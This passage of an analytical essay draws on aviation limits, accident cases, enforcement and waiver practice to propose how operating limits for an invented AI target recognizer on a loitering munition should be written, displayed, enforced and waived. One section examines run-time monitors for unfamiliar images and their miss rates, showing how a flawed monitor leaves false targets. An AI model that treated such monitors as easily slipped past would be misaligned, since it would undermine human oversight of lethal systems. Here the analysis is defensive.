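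### Whether approval can replace judgment

Deveraux argues that if a trained and certified staff has properly planned a lawful attack, its work already amounts to the appropriate human judgment the directive requires. The weapon can then finish the attack without further human approval. This follows naturally from Cummings's view that the best decisions come early, and it is practical where the enemy jams radio links.

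The philosopher Robert Sparrow, whom Deveraux quotes, gives a reason to resist it. Even a weapon that could reliably tell combatants from civilians might not be able to tell legitimate targets from illegitimate ones, because legitimacy depends on context, often political context. Deveraux replies that this difficulty mostly concerns attacks on people on foot, and that armies could restrict the weapons to other targets. Sparrow accepts that surrender is easier to recognize in some other kinds of warfare.

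The reply is weaker for armored vehicles than it first appears. The hypothetical recognizer might correctly label a tank on open farmland at 1.2 km in July, with every condition within its limits. But the crew might have climbed out with their hands up, or the tank might be a wreck with children playing on it. An attack would then be wrong even though the label is correct, and no amount of testing for false targets would have revealed the problem.

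People miss such things too. Ramos (2026) argues for human judgment, but the essay's title, *We Shot the Wrong People*, is a reminder of how badly that judgment can fail. Cummings would say that this is why the important decisions should be made before the shooting. But even after careful approval beforehand, an operator can still look at the picture before the munition strikes, if the radio link allows it.

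Aviation relies on both approved limits and the pilot's judgment. A pilot who stays within every limitation in the manual can still be guilty of careless flying, and is expected to turn back when something looks wrong. An army could write the same rule for a recognizer. Approval of the limits would permit an operator to consider an attack, but the operator would remain responsible for deciding whether to make it.

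## Presenting the limits to the people who must obey them

An approved limit has no effect until the person at the controls has it in a form they can use. A pilot of the invented airliner in the speed example would encounter its maximum operating speed of 340 knots in five places: the approved flight manual, the operating manual, the airspeed indicator, a warning sound and training.

### One speed in five places

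The limitations section of the approved manual gives a maximum speed of 340 knots. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, it must add that pilots may not deliberately exceed this speed at any stage of a flight, unless they have authorization to go faster for testing or training. Descending at 343 knots to make up time would be a deliberate breach, but being carried to 343 by a gust would not. If the limit is based on how air compresses near the speed of sound, the manual must also describe the symptoms of going too fast and how to recover.

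Airline pilots usually work from a copy of a limit rather than looking it up in the approved flight manual. Manufacturers once wrote that manual for use in the cockpit. As equipment grew more complex, they moved checklists and system descriptions into a separate operating manual, and the FAA says the approved manual for many airliners has become more of a reference document. Copying a number is easy, but the explanation around it can get lost, and a manufacturer can leave out something important, as Boeing did with MCAS on the 737 MAX.

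The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) requires airspeed limits on the instrument panel to be "easily read and understood by the flight crew", and EASA's *CS 25.1541 General* has the same requirement. Whether a limit is easy to understand depends partly on its units. Engineers calculate structural speeds as equivalent airspeeds, but the cockpit indicator shows something closer to calibrated airspeed, which is higher at altitude. At 35,000 feet and the invented airliner's Mach limit of 0.82, the equivalent airspeed is about 263 knots and the calibrated airspeed about 279. A pilot can't be expected to convert one into the other in flight. On many airliners, a computer moves a marker along the speed scale as the airplane climbs, so the pilot only has to stay below the marker.

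The overspeed warning comes slightly above the limit, at 346 knots. The Code of Federal Regulations requires it to sound different from other warnings, and the section *Aural speed warning device* prohibits anyone from flying a transport airplane in air commerce without one. The manufacturer has to allow for differences between devices, so if they vary by 2 knots either way, it must set them for 344. Pilots have to learn in training that silence doesn't mean they are within the limit, because at 343 knots they are already over it and may hear nothing.

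The invented recognizer's range limit of 1.75 km would need the same chain, and differences in how distance is measured could cause trouble there too. The makers measured range along the line from the camera to the vehicle. If the operator's screen showed distance on the map instead, a vehicle at 1.75 km on the map would be 1.85 km from a munition flying at 600 m. An operator who read the screen correctly would still have used up 100 m of the margin.

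### What to write and what to leave out

Besides mandatory wording, the FAA draft recommends the active voice and short, explicit sentences with clear boundaries. It also recommends keeping the manual as short as practicable, because extra information in the limitations section can dilute the essential part. Manufacturers should not repeat rules that already bind the operator. By the same reasoning, a recognizer's limitations sheet should not restate the laws of war.

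A manual that covers several models of an airplane has to show which limits apply to which model. System limitations may include a software identifier if the crew can display it. The draft recommends noting when a limit comes from a special condition or a safety order, so that a later editor doesn't delete it by accident.

The FAA also gives everyday words fixed meanings. A "warning" marks a procedure that prevents injury or death, a "caution" marks one that prevents damage to equipment, and a "note" marks one that needs special emphasis. A writer who uses "caution" loosely could therefore lead a pilot to think that only the equipment is at risk.

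However, a limit shortened to a bare number leaves readers to guess the reason for it, and they may guess wrong.

### American 587: a true statement that pilots misread

On November 12, 2001, American Airlines flight 587, an Airbus A300-600, crashed shortly after leaving New York's Kennedy airport, killing all 260 people aboard and five on the ground. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the first officer's rudder pedal inputs had overloaded the tail fin until it broke off. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2004) lists the airplane's sensitive rudder controls and parts of the airline's training program as contributing factors.

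The investigators also found that many pilots misunderstood the published maneuvering speed, which is the highest speed at which an airplane in steady flight can withstand one abrupt, full movement of one control. Engineers consider pitch, roll and yaw separately and assume that the airplane returns to steady flight after each input, so they do not consider a full left rudder input followed by a full right one. But an American Airlines manager told the NTSB that most of the airline's pilots believed alternating full rudder inputs could not damage the structure below maneuvering speed.

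Official texts had encouraged this belief. The regulation required manuals to state that pilots should confine full rudder and aileron inputs to speeds below maneuvering speed. That was true, but a reader could easily take it to mean that every full input below that speed was safe. An FAA handbook for pilots nearly said so outright, stating that below maneuvering speed no combination of control movements should overload the airplane. The airline's A300 operating manual mentioned maneuvering speed only once, as the 270-knot speed for flying through turbulence.

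The training made things worse. Some classes encouraged pilots to use the rudder to control roll. One simulator exercise encouraged large rudder inputs without showing how far a real airplane would swing sideways or how much that would load the fin. It is still unclear how much the misunderstanding contributed to the crash. The NTSB did not include it in the probable cause, and the first officer died, so nobody could ask him what he had believed.

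The FAA's *Maneuvering Speed Limitation Statement* (2010) changed the wording required in flight manuals. Manuals must still restrict full control inputs to speeds below maneuvering speed. They must now also state that pilots should avoid rapid and large alternating inputs, and full inputs on more than one axis at once, because these may break the structure at any speed. Manufacturers had already put similar wording in the manuals of all major airliners in US service.

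A member of the public objected that pilots would not know what "rapid and large" meant. The FAA answered that the dictionary meaning was enough. The limitation is weak by the agency's own drafting rules, since it has no clear boundary and uses "should" instead of "must". But the answer is reasonable here. The first officer had made five alternating full rudder inputs, which the FAA said no pilot would need for any reason, so a pilot loses nothing by avoiding anything close to that. A vague limit is a bigger problem when people have a strong reason to go near it, as an operator would if the enemy parked beside trees.

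Better wording did not stop pilots from misusing the rudder, according to FAA's *Yaw Maneuver Conditions* (2022). In a 2006 worldwide survey, many airline pilots did not know to avoid rudder reversals below maneuvering speed, even after specific training. In January 2008, an Air Canada crew made four reversals and exceeded the limit load by 29%. Both cases predate the 2010 rule, so they don't test its exact wording, but manufacturers and airlines had already been changing manuals and training for several years.

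The FAA concluded that training alone would not stop rudder reversals. It now requires new types of airliner with powered rudders to withstand a full pedal input followed by three full reversals. Airbus and Textron Aviation had asked for only one reversal and argued that better training would be more effective. The FAA kept three because the load on the fin rises with each reversal up to about the third.

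### Continental 1404: a clear limit and the wrong wind

The pilots of Continental Airlines flight 1404 understood their limit correctly. On December 20, 2008, their Boeing 737-500 ran off the side of a runway at Denver during takeoff in a gusty crosswind and caught fire. The captain and five passengers suffered serious injuries. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2010) shows how much the available wind figures differed:

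| Figure | Wind or crosswind | Known to the crew? |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded airport broadcast, 20 minutes earlier | 11 knots | Yes |
| Tower's report with the takeoff clearance | 27 knots | Yes |
| Continental's crosswind guideline | 33 knots | Yes |
| Airport wind on the controller's display | 35 knots, gusting to 40 | No |
| Gusts during the takeoff run, from later analysis | Up to 45 knots | No |

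The controller followed normal practice and read out the wind from a sensor near the far end of the runway. Another sensor, closer to where the airplane would accelerate, was recording stronger winds. The NTSB concluded that the captain would probably have delayed the takeoff or asked for another runway if the controller had reported the stronger winds. The pilots had noticed clouds moving fast, but the reported wind of 27 knots was below the 33-knot limit, and the captain had plenty of experience with crosswinds.

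The captain's experience did not include winds like these. Simulator training had included a steady 35-knot crosswind, but the airline's simulators did not reproduce gusts below about 50 feet. In the previous eight years, only 4 of 250,327 takeoffs by the airline's 737-500s had involved a crosswind of 30 knots or more. A pilot could therefore go a whole career without coming close to the crosswind guideline.

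The NTSB did not count Continental's 33-knot guideline as a factor in the accident, because the reported wind was below it, but it did examine the figure's origin. Continental had taken the demonstrated crosswind for one version of the 737 and applied it to its whole 737 fleet. The figure was lower than both the demonstrated value of 35 knots that Boeing had published for the 737-500 and Boeing's guideline of 40 knots for all 737s. The NTSB points out that a demonstrated value comes from three takeoffs and landings by a highly skilled test pilot in whatever wind was available. Boeing had based its 40 knots mainly on a desktop simulation that did not assess how gusts affect handling. None of the three figures was good evidence of what an ordinary pilot could handle in gusts, and the NTSB recommended that the FAA require limits that account for gusts.

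A recognizer's operator could be misled in a similar way. Suppose the munition calculates thermal contrast by comparing a vehicle with the whole field. A tractor beside a sun-warmed stone wall could have a displayed contrast of 3 when its contrast with the wall is only 1. The operator would read the number correctly and obey the limit, but the contrast would have been measured against the wrong background. The sheet or the display therefore has to state how the munition measures each quantity, and operators should practice with footage from close to the limits.

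### A limitations sheet for the invented recognizer

The sheet below uses invented results from the narrower, 27-cell test plan for the invented recognizer. The nine cells with a contrast below 1 produced false targets, and the other 18 each produced none in 299 trials.

| Subject | Limit | How the operator checks | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Use only version 4.2. | Startup screen | Testers ran every trial on 4.2. Versions 4.0 and 4.1 failed. |
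| Targets | Attack only tracked armored vehicles. | Label and picture | The recognizer found at least 90% of them in each permitted cell. Testers tried no other armored types. |
| Range | Fly at 600 m. Do not attack on a label beyond 1.75 km. | Height and camera-to-vehicle range on the screen | Tests reached 2.0 km. The margin covers range errors and vehicle movement. |
| Contrast | Do not attack on a label with a contrast below 1. | Number beside the label | 31 false targets in 2,691 trials below 1, and none in 5,382 trials at 1 or above. |
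| Background | Use only over open farmland, from June 1 to November 30. | Approved map and date | All training and test footage came from these places and months. |
| Obscuration | Do not attack a vehicle that is partly hidden or within 50 m of trees or buildings. | Picture and map | Testers filmed only vehicles in full view. The 50 m is a judgment. |
| Prohibited uses | Do not use over snow. Do not let the munition attack without an operator's decision. Do not declare an area clear because there are no labels. | Picture and mode switch | No tests over snow or without an operator. The recognizer misses up to 10% of tracked vehicles. |

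Operators need the first three columns in front of them. The evidence could go on the back for anyone who wants to change a limit. A planner could see there, for example, that the range limit was calculated, while the 50 m figure came from someone's judgment and may be too small.

The maneuvering-speed case suggests adding one more line to the front: "A label can be wrong even when every limit is met." This line arguably describes a shortcoming, which the FAA advises against in its draft guidance on limitations. But in its statement on maneuvering speed, the FAA itself warns of a danger that remains below the limit, because pilots had assumed there was none.

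An operator who reads that the false-target rate is "below 1%" may think that at least 99 labels in 100 are correct. On the road in the earlier example, where civilian vehicles far outnumbered armored ones, about half the labels were wrong at a rate of 1%. That example would probably be more useful to the operator than the percentage.

### A poor line and a usable one

The makers might have preferred to write "use caution in cluttered terrain," which would protect them because they could say that they had warned everyone. But one operator could read this as a ban on attacks in woods, and another as advice to look twice. Because the warning does not define "cluttered" or require any particular action, an investigator could not tell afterwards whether an operator had broken it.

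The limit "Do not attack a vehicle within 50 m of trees or buildings" is usable because an operator can measure the distance on a map and knows not to attack if the vehicle is too close. Two operators looking at the same screen should reach the same answer.

A precise limit, such as a minimum distance from trees, can still be wrong. A field full of hay bales and parked trailers is cluttered even if the nearest tree is 300 m away, but the limit permits an attack there. An operator told only to avoid clutter might hesitate. The best solution is probably to keep the precise limit, test the recognizer in fields like this, and add a second precise limit if it performs badly.

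### Checks that come too late

Before launch, an operator can check only the software version, the date, the map and the planned height. The sheet would therefore work better in two parts, one for launch and one for attack.

The attack part may take longer than the operator has. If checking the type, range, contrast, surroundings and picture takes 3 seconds each, the operator needs 15 seconds. A vehicle moving at 40 km/h covers 167 m in that time, so one that is 200 m from the trees when the checks start could be only 33 m away when they end. The operator would therefore have to check the distance to the trees last.

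Operators may never be able to tell which variant of a target they are looking at, however the limit is worded, because the picture may not show side armor or netting that was missing from the tests.

### Several conditions near their limits at once

The sheet lists each condition separately, so it permits an attack at 1.74 km with a contrast of 1.1, close to both limits. The tests included this combination only as part of a larger cell. Suppose the recognizer mislabels 10% of civilian vehicles when range and contrast are both this poor, and 15 of the cell's 299 trials took place under those conditions. The chance that those 15 trials would produce no false target is 0.9¹⁵, or 21%, so the cell could well have passed.

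Flight manuals deal with combinations by using charts, as they do for maximum takeoff weight. The makers could do the same for range and contrast:

| Contrast beside the label | Maximum range |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | Do not attack |
| 1 to 2 | 1.25 km |
| Above 2 | 1.75 km |

A table of limits is easy enough to use with two conditions. A third condition would require a separate table for each of its levels, and an operator under fire would not look through them. Pilots, by contrast, use their charts before takeoff, usually with time to check the answer.

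### How many lines people can follow

Each added line also makes the others harder to remember. If an operator correctly applies each line 98% of the time, and mistakes on different lines are independent, the chance of applying all seven is 0.98⁷, or 87%. With 20 lines it falls to 67%. The real figures would depend on training and stress, but a sheet with a line for every known weakness could lead to more violations than a shorter one.

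Experiments with AI advice also favor simple limits. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) had people work with a simulated AI adviser and learn from experience when to expect its errors. People did worse when the pattern of errors was more complicated or partly random. They had to discover the pattern for themselves, so the result applies only indirectly to a printed sheet of limits.

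Experience can also make an operator trust a stated limit less. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019), Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach found that people's trust depended on both the accuracy the researchers stated and the accuracy people observed, and that what they observed could change the effect of the stated figure. The participants were members of the public, not soldiers, but an operator could easily react the same way. Suppose the recognizer has a false-target rate of 5% beyond 1.75 km. An operator who watches it handle 20 civilian vehicles beyond that range has a 36% chance of seeing no errors, and might decide that the limit is too cautious.

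An army can find out how its operators understand the sheet before there is an accident. It could give 40 operators the sheet and 25 recorded scenes, and ask them whether the sheet permits an attack in each scene. If the wrong answers are scattered, the operators probably need more practice. If 30 of the 40 make the same mistake on the same scene, the line that covers that scene is badly written, and the army should rewrite it and test it again on operators who haven't seen the first version.

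## Enforcing the limits and allowing exceptions

An operator can understand a limitations sheet and still break a limit, by mistake or because the target seems worth it. Pilots sometimes break flight-manual limits for similar reasons. To enforce those limits, aviation uses punishment, recorded flight data, cockpit warnings and, on some airplanes, flight controls that prevent the crew from exceeding a limit.

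### Punishing pilots and companies

A pilot who breaks a flight-manual limitation violates 14 CFR 91.9, and the FAA can suspend or revoke that pilot's certificate. It can also fine the company that operates the aircraft. The pilot can appeal to the NTSB, which is independent of the FAA, and then to a federal court.

Criminal trials are rare, but one followed an accident on February 2, 2005, when a charter jet failed to leave the ground at Teterboro, New Jersey. Its center of gravity was ahead of the forward limit, so the nose wouldn't come up at the normal speed. The crew braked too late, and the jet crossed a highway, hit a car and ran into a warehouse. Nobody died, but both pilots and two people in the car suffered serious injuries. Prosecutors alleged that the company, Platinum Jet Management, had been loading extra fuel wherever it was cheap and falsifying weight and balance records to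 hide the effect. In 2010 a jury convicted Michael and Paul Brassington, brothers who had helped found the company. They received prison sentences of 30 and 18 months.

According to the prosecutors, the company had loaded other flights the same way. Those flights landed safely, so nobody looked at the paperwork.

The threat of punishment can also make pilots hide their mistakes. The United States deals with this through a reporting system run by NASA, which is not a regulator. A pilot who breaks a rule inadvertently and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

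### Recording every flight

Newer American airliners record at least 88 quantities, including speed, altitude and the position of the controls. Investigators use the recorders after a crash, but airlines learn more from ordinary flights. Their software searches the data for exceedances, such as when the invented airliner flew faster than its limit of 340 knots. One flight at 344 knots may have met a gust, but thirty such flights in a month, all descending toward the same airport, suggest that air traffic controllers there are keeping airplanes high for too long.

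European rules require flight-data monitoring for airliners above 27 tonnes. In the United States it is voluntary, and the FAA has agreed not to use the data to punish airlines or pilots except for criminal or deliberate acts. Without that promise, many airlines would probably not collect the data.

### Limits that the controls enforce

Warnings such as the overspeed alarm leave the decision to the crew. The Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, enforces some limits automatically. In normal operation its computers hold the load on the wings to 2.5 g, even if the pilot pulls the control stick all the way back, and the bank angle to 67°. They also keep the airplane from stalling and raise the nose if it flies too fast. Boeing chose softer limits for its 777, whose controls become heavier near the limits, but a pilot can still exceed the limits by applying enough force.

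Supporters of soft limits can point to China Airlines flight 006. In 1985 this Boeing 747 rolled over and dived about 30,000 feet toward the Pacific. The crew recovered by pulling about 5 g, twice the load that airliners normally have to withstand without damage. The tail lost large pieces, but everyone survived. A hard limit of 2.5 g might have prevented the recovery, although the computers that enforce such a limit might also have stopped the airplane from rolling over.

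Automatic protection also depends on its sensors. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed probes of an Air France A330 over the Atlantic. Without reliable speeds, the computers turned off their stall protection, and the pilots stalled the airplane. All 228 people aboard died. In 2008, faulty readings of the angle between the wing and the airflow made the computers on a Qantas A330 react to a stall that wasn't happening. They twice pushed the nose down, injuring more than 100 people.

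### How often crews obey

Some of the best evidence on compliance concerns a rule that isn't in the flight manual. Most airlines require an approach to be stable by a set height, often 1,000 feet in cloud or 500 feet in clear weather. Stable means that the airplane is on the right path, at close to the right speed, descending at no more than about 1,000 feet per minute and ready to land. Otherwise the crew must abandon the approach and climb away.

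In a project on go-arounds completed in 2017, the nonprofit Flight Safety Foundation estimated that 3.5% to 4% of approaches were unstable and found that crews continued about 97% of these to a landing. At the higher rate, 100,000 approaches would include 4,000 unstable ones, and crews would land from about 3,880 of them and go around from about 120.

The figure is for company rules, not flight-manual limitations, which crews probably obey more often. It is still worrying for limits on a recognizer, because these crews were trained professionals who knew the rule and knew that their flights were probably being recorded. Many pilots in the foundation's research thought the criteria were unrealistic, and managers often did little to enforce them. Most unstable approaches also end in a normal landing, so a pilot can become more convinced after each one that the rule is too strict, just as an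 operator could after seeing a few correct labels beyond 1.75 km.

### Orders, logs and locks for a weapon

Article 92 of the US Uniform Code of Military Justice already allows up to two years in confinement for a soldier who violates a lawful general order. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the soldier knew about a general order, but they do for most lesser orders. An army that wanted the invented recognizer's limits to bind everyone would therefore have reason to issue them as a general order.

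The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) nearly has an equivalent of 91.9. It requires combatant commanders, the officers who run US operations in each region, to use autonomous weapons "in a manner consistent with their design, testing, certification" and approval. That duty also covers semi-autonomous weapons, so it would apply to the invented munition. But it falls on a handful of very senior officers and doesn't refer to any numbered limits. Operators must follow "weapon system safety rules", which the directive defines as guidance from a competent authority. An army could issue its limitations sheet as safety rules.

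Punishment is less reliable in military targeting than in civil aviation. The FAA has no stake in whether a charter flight arrives, but the commander who decides whether to discipline an operator may have wanted or ordered the attack.

Records would help, and Congress is considering several proposals to require them. A Senate committee's draft defense bill would make the Pentagon keep records of target selection data and logic, according to the Arms Control Association. It would also create a repository for failures, unintended behavior and near misses. The U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), a separate bill from Senator Adam Schiff, would require records of the operator's actions as well, with enough detail for a review after the attack. It covers semi-autonomous weapons that use AI to recommend targets, which would include the invented recognizer.

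Schiff's bill would also make a designated commander accountable for each attack or class of attacks. But it defines that commander as the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with authority over the weapon, who could be a general who oversees thousands of attacks and never hears about a particular one. A log that also names the operator and the officer who authorized the mission would be more useful.

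A munition destroys itself when it works, so its log has to be kept at the operator's station, unlike an airliner's recorder, which survives the crash. For each attack, the log could hold the software version, range, contrast, label, confidence score, time and picture. An infrared picture of 640 by 512 pixels, at two bytes per pixel, takes up about two-thirds of a megabyte, so storage isn't an obstacle. But if jamming cut the radio link before the munition struck, the last pictures would be lost.

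Such a log would show that an operator attacked at 1.9 km, but not whether the vehicle was a tank, because the recognizer may have mislabeled it. Reviewers would need pictures from another source or an account from someone who had visited the site. The committee's draft would make the Pentagon's testing office responsible for checking that these weapons work in realistic conditions, but the office faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

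The makers could also build some limits into the munition, so that it refuses to attack outside them. This table goes through the invented limitations sheet:

| Limit | Could software block the attack? | How the block could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Version 4.2 only | Yes, at startup | Someone installs a mislabeled version |
| 1.75 km | Yes | Wrong height or map error |
| Contrast of at least 1 | Yes | Comparison with the wrong background |
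| Open farmland, June to November | Yes, from position and date | Jammed navigation or an old map |
| 50 m from trees or buildings | Mostly | A new building that isn't on the map |
| Vehicle not partly hidden | Only with another learned model | The second model misses the hidden part |
| No snow | Only with a weather report or another model | A local snowfall |

A block suits a munition better than an airplane in one respect, because a munition can refrain from attacking, while an airplane has to keep flying whatever its computers do. The rule in Directive 3000.09 that a weapon must stop or request operator input relies on this ability to refrain, and it covers environmental limits as well as limits on time and area.

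Blocking an attack can endanger the soldiers who were counting on the munition, and an enemy could learn to trigger the block. If the munition blocks attacks whenever it loses its position fix, anyone with a jammer can disarm it. But if the farmland limit stops applying without a fix, a jammer can remove the limit, as ice removed the A330's stall protection. Losing the limit is worse for civilians, so the better design blocks the attack by default and lets the operator confirm the position from landmarks in the picture.

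### Monitors for unfamiliar pictures

None of these blocks would catch a vehicle or landscape that looks unlike anything in the tests. To detect one, the munition would need a run-time monitor that checks the image itself. The Department of Defense's AI guidebook includes a run-time assurance architecture, in which a simpler component monitors a complex one and intervenes when it detects a problem.

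A common type of monitor gives each picture a familiarity score. It calculates the score from the internal numbers that the network computes before producing a label, or from the strengths of the network's possible answers. Engineers score thousands of familiar pictures and set a threshold that, say, 95% of them pass. In use, the monitor flags any picture that scores below the threshold, so its false-alarm rate on familiar pictures is 5% by design. Engineers still have to measure its miss rate, which is the share of unfamiliar pictures that it fails to flag.

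In a paper presented in 2024, Kai Xu and colleagues measured how often a monitor called SCALE missed unfamiliar pictures. They used networks trained to sort everyday photographs into 1,000 categories. With false alarms on 5% of familiar pictures, the monitor missed about 17% of pictures that were clearly different from the training data and about 60% of those that resembled the familiar categories. These rates may not hold for infrared footage, and later monitors may do better. But the 60% figure is the relevant one for the invented recognizer, because the dangerous unfamiliar object is one that looks a bit like a tank.

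Even a much better monitor leaves many errors. Imagine that the invented munition passes 1,000 civilian vehicles, of which 100 are unfamiliar. The recognizer mislabels 1% of the familiar ones and 30% of the unfamiliar ones, so without a monitor there are 9 + 30 = 39 false targets. If a monitor misses 20% of unfamiliar vehicles, and its misses are independent of the recognizer's mistakes, it leaves 6 of the 30 false targets, plus nearly all of the 9. But both components may use the same internal numbers, in which case the monitor will probably also miss a tractor that the recognizer mislabels as a tank. In the worst case, the recognizer mislabels all 20 of the unfamiliar vehicles that the monitor misses, so 20 of the 30 false targets remain instead of 6.

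| Monitor | False targets left if misses are unrelated to mistakes | False targets left in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 39 |
| Misses 20% | 15 | 29 |
| Misses 60% | 27 | 39 |

Testers should therefore report how many false targets get past both the recognizer and the monitor. The monitor's miss rate alone could make the pair look much safer than it is.

False alarms are also a problem, because operators who see many of them tend to stop paying attention to them. In the same example, the monitor with a 20% miss rate would correctly flag 80 unfamiliar vehicles and wrongly flag 45 familiar ones. If only 10 of the 1,000 vehicles were unfamiliar, it would flag 8 of them and about 50 familiar ones, so six alarms in seven would be false. A monitor that judged every frame separately, at 30 frames a second, could produce 90 false alarms a minute over ordinary farmland. Its makers would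 have to design it to combine several frames before raising an alarm.

The US Air Force had a similar problem with a system that pulls F-16 fighters away from the ground. Pilots who fly low on purpose would have hated frequent interruptions, so engineers made the system calculate the time left before impact and wait until almost the last moment, when any attentive pilot would already have pulled up. The system has saved at least ten pilots. A recognizer's monitor can't wait like this, because no quantity measures the time left before a false label.

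Nobody can test such a monitor completely, either, because testers can draw a random sample of civilian vehicles but not of everything they haven't thought of. A miss rate measured on snow, orchards and combine harvesters applies to those three and is only weak evidence about anything else. So a monitor is a useful addition to the written limits, but having one is a poor reason to relax them.

### When pilots may break a limit

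Every part of this enforcement has exceptions. The broadest is in 14 CFR 91.3, which lets the pilot in command deviate from the general operating rules in an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action. Those rules include 91.9, which requires pilots to comply with flight-manual limits. The pilot may deviate only as far as the emergency requires, and must send the FAA a written report if asked.

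The invented airliner weighs 70 tonnes after takeoff, and its maximum landing weight is 62 tonnes. If a fire breaks out in the cargo hold, the captain can land at once, 8 tonnes over the limit. US rules require the landing gear to withstand touching down at a descent rate of 10 feet per second at the design landing weight, and 6 feet per second at the higher design takeoff weight. A gentle landing at 70 tonnes is therefore over the limit but within the range that engineers have analyzed, and mechanics inspect the airplane afterwards.

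Other exceptions need approval in advance. The FAA can issue a special flight permit for an aircraft that doesn't meet all its requirements but can still fly safely, for example to reach a repair shop. It can also allow extra weight for a long flight over water, but only for fuel and the equipment needed for the trip. The applicant has to describe the purpose, the route, the crew and every requirement the aircraft doesn't meet. The FAA then adds whatever restrictions it considers necessary.

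Airlines also use a minimum equipment list, an approved list of items that may be out of order when an airplane departs. Each item has conditions and usually a repair deadline, commonly 3, 10 or 120 days. A crew might be allowed to leave with a broken weather radar if there are no thunderstorms on the route. The list is attractive because engineers decide what is acceptable months earlier, without a full airplane waiting at the gate.

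Armed forces also allow exceptions. Britain allows special clearances within the Release to Service, the document that sets a military aircraft's limits. A clearance with limited evidence covers a use for which some of the normal evidence is missing. An operational emergency clearance allows a higher risk than usual, but only when the need justifies it. Under Canada's "primacy of operations", described earlier, a commander can accept in writing a reduced level of safety. Fugger says the risk assessment should cover each hazard's probability and consequences, steps to avoid it, and steps to take if it happens.

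### Exceptions for a recognizer

An army could copy the minimum equipment list almost directly. The invented munition's list might allow it to fly with a broken contrast display, but only for observation, and require a repair within three days.

Emergency authority is harder to copy. The captain with a fire aboard can rely on an analysis of heavy landings. The invented recognizer has similar evidence for range, because testers went out to 2.0 km and the limit is 1.75 km. An operator who attacked at 1.9 km in an emergency would lose some margin but would still be using a recognizer with a tested error rate. There is no such evidence for villages or snow, so a commander who filled in Fugger's assessment for a village would have to leave the first entry, probability, blank.

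Real emergencies may also need this exception less often than it seems. The sheet prohibits attacking on the basis of the recognizer's label outside the limits. An operator who sees a vehicle fire at friendly troops no longer relies mainly on the label to judge the vehicle hostile, and can attack it under the normal rules because it fired. The exception matters for vehicles that have done nothing hostile yet, where a wrong label is most likely to kill someone uninvolved.

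Directive 3000.09 allows its senior reviews to be waived for "urgent military need." Any of four senior officials can ask for a waiver, and the directive doesn't define the phrase, set an end date for the waiver or require a written reason. Human Rights Watch (2023) calls the waiver a significant loophole. It isn't clear whether anyone has used it. In 2019 the Pentagon said that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review. Breaking Defense (2023) points out that this could mean either that no weapon had met the criteria for review or that those that did had received waivers.

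Congress has since required the defense secretary to notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days of any waiver under Directive 3000.09. The provision, reproduced in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, also covers any directive that replaces 3000.09. The notice must give the reason, describe the weapon and state how long the waiver is expected to last. But the committees may learn of a waiver only after soldiers have used the weapon, and the provision doesn't end the waiver on the expected date.

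The waiver removes a review before the weapon reaches soldiers, but it doesn't permit a particular attack outside the weapon's tested conditions. The directive has no procedure for permitting such an attack. Without specific approval, commanders may not use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that takes it outside its exemption. For the invented munition, that would rule out letting it attack without an operator's decision.

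### Who is in danger when someone breaks a limit

A captain who lands 8 tonnes overweight may die if that decision is wrong. The captain has as much to lose as anyone aboard, which is a large part of why the law can trust pilots with such broad authority. The arrangement isn't perfect, since passengers have no vote on the landing and the people under the flight path don't know about it.

If the invented recognizer labels a farmer's tractor as a tank and the operator of a loitering munition attacks, the farmer dies and the operator, who may be many kilometers away, is unharmed. The farmer never agreed to the risk, couldn't have refused it and isn't present when a commander weighs it. Airline passengers can choose another carrier and have a regulator to act for them, but farmers in a war zone have neither protection. If nobody checks what the munition hit, their deaths may not even be counted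 as errors.

Pilots have a personal reason to respect a limit they don't fully understand. For an operator, however, obeying the limit can be the dangerous choice, because a tank the munition doesn't attack may kill the operator's friends. An emergency authority modeled on 91.3 would therefore let the person with the strongest reason to override the limit decide whether to do so.

A serious reply is that commanders have always made decisions that endanger people who didn't consent. An officer who orders artillery fire near a village has to estimate the harm to civilians, and armed forces commonly require a more senior officer's approval when the estimate is high. These officers can be held responsible under military law. On this view, a recognizer used outside its limits is one more risky weapon, and a strict ban could make things worse for civilians by leading the commander to use a cruder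 one.

The reply has merit, as a hypothetical example illustrates. Suppose artillery fire on a tank beside a barn would be expected to injure two civilians. The munition would injure no civilians if the vehicle is a tank, but three on average if it isn't. The munition would be expected to injure fewer civilians than artillery as long as fewer than two-thirds of such attacks would hit the wrong vehicle. Even a poorly tested recognizer with a careful operator might have an error rate below that.

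The calculation fails if the commander would not have used artillery. If the commander would otherwise have waited an hour for a better view, the munition should be compared with waiting, which might injure nobody. Commanders who want to attack will be tempted to compare it with the worst alternative they can think of. The comparison is also uneven because artillery officers have long experience of how far shells scatter, while the recognizer's error rate beside that barn is a guess.

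### A waiver with a name and an end

These difficulties don't justify banning all exceptions, but they are a good reason to take the decision away from the operator and to write it down. A waiver for the invented munition might read as follows:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Limit relaxed | Distance from buildings, from 50 m to 20 m |
| Place and time | One area of 3 km by 2 km, for 12 hours |
| Reason | Tanks beside barns are shelling a bridge that troops must cross |
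| Alternative considered | Artillery; waiting until dark |
| Evidence | None below 50 m |
| Extra precaution | A second operator identifies each vehicle with a different camera |
| Who accepts the risk | The division commander, by name |
| Afterwards | All pictures and results go to the approving authority within 72 hours |

The entry for evidence is probably the most valuable, because a commander who has none must sign next to the word "none". The name gives investigators someone to question. The time limit restores the old rule unless somebody acts, whereas a waiver with no end date tends to become the new rule. The report to the approving authority provides information about untested conditions, though a handful of attacks would be weak evidence.

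Some limits should have no waiver. An army has no good reason to use software that failed its tests when a version that passed is available. It could also refuse waivers for attacks made without an operator's decision.

The waiver has to be quick enough for troops under fire to use. If the form took two days, officers would start ignoring it. A commander could approve the waiver by radio and sign the form within a day, as long as the log records the call.

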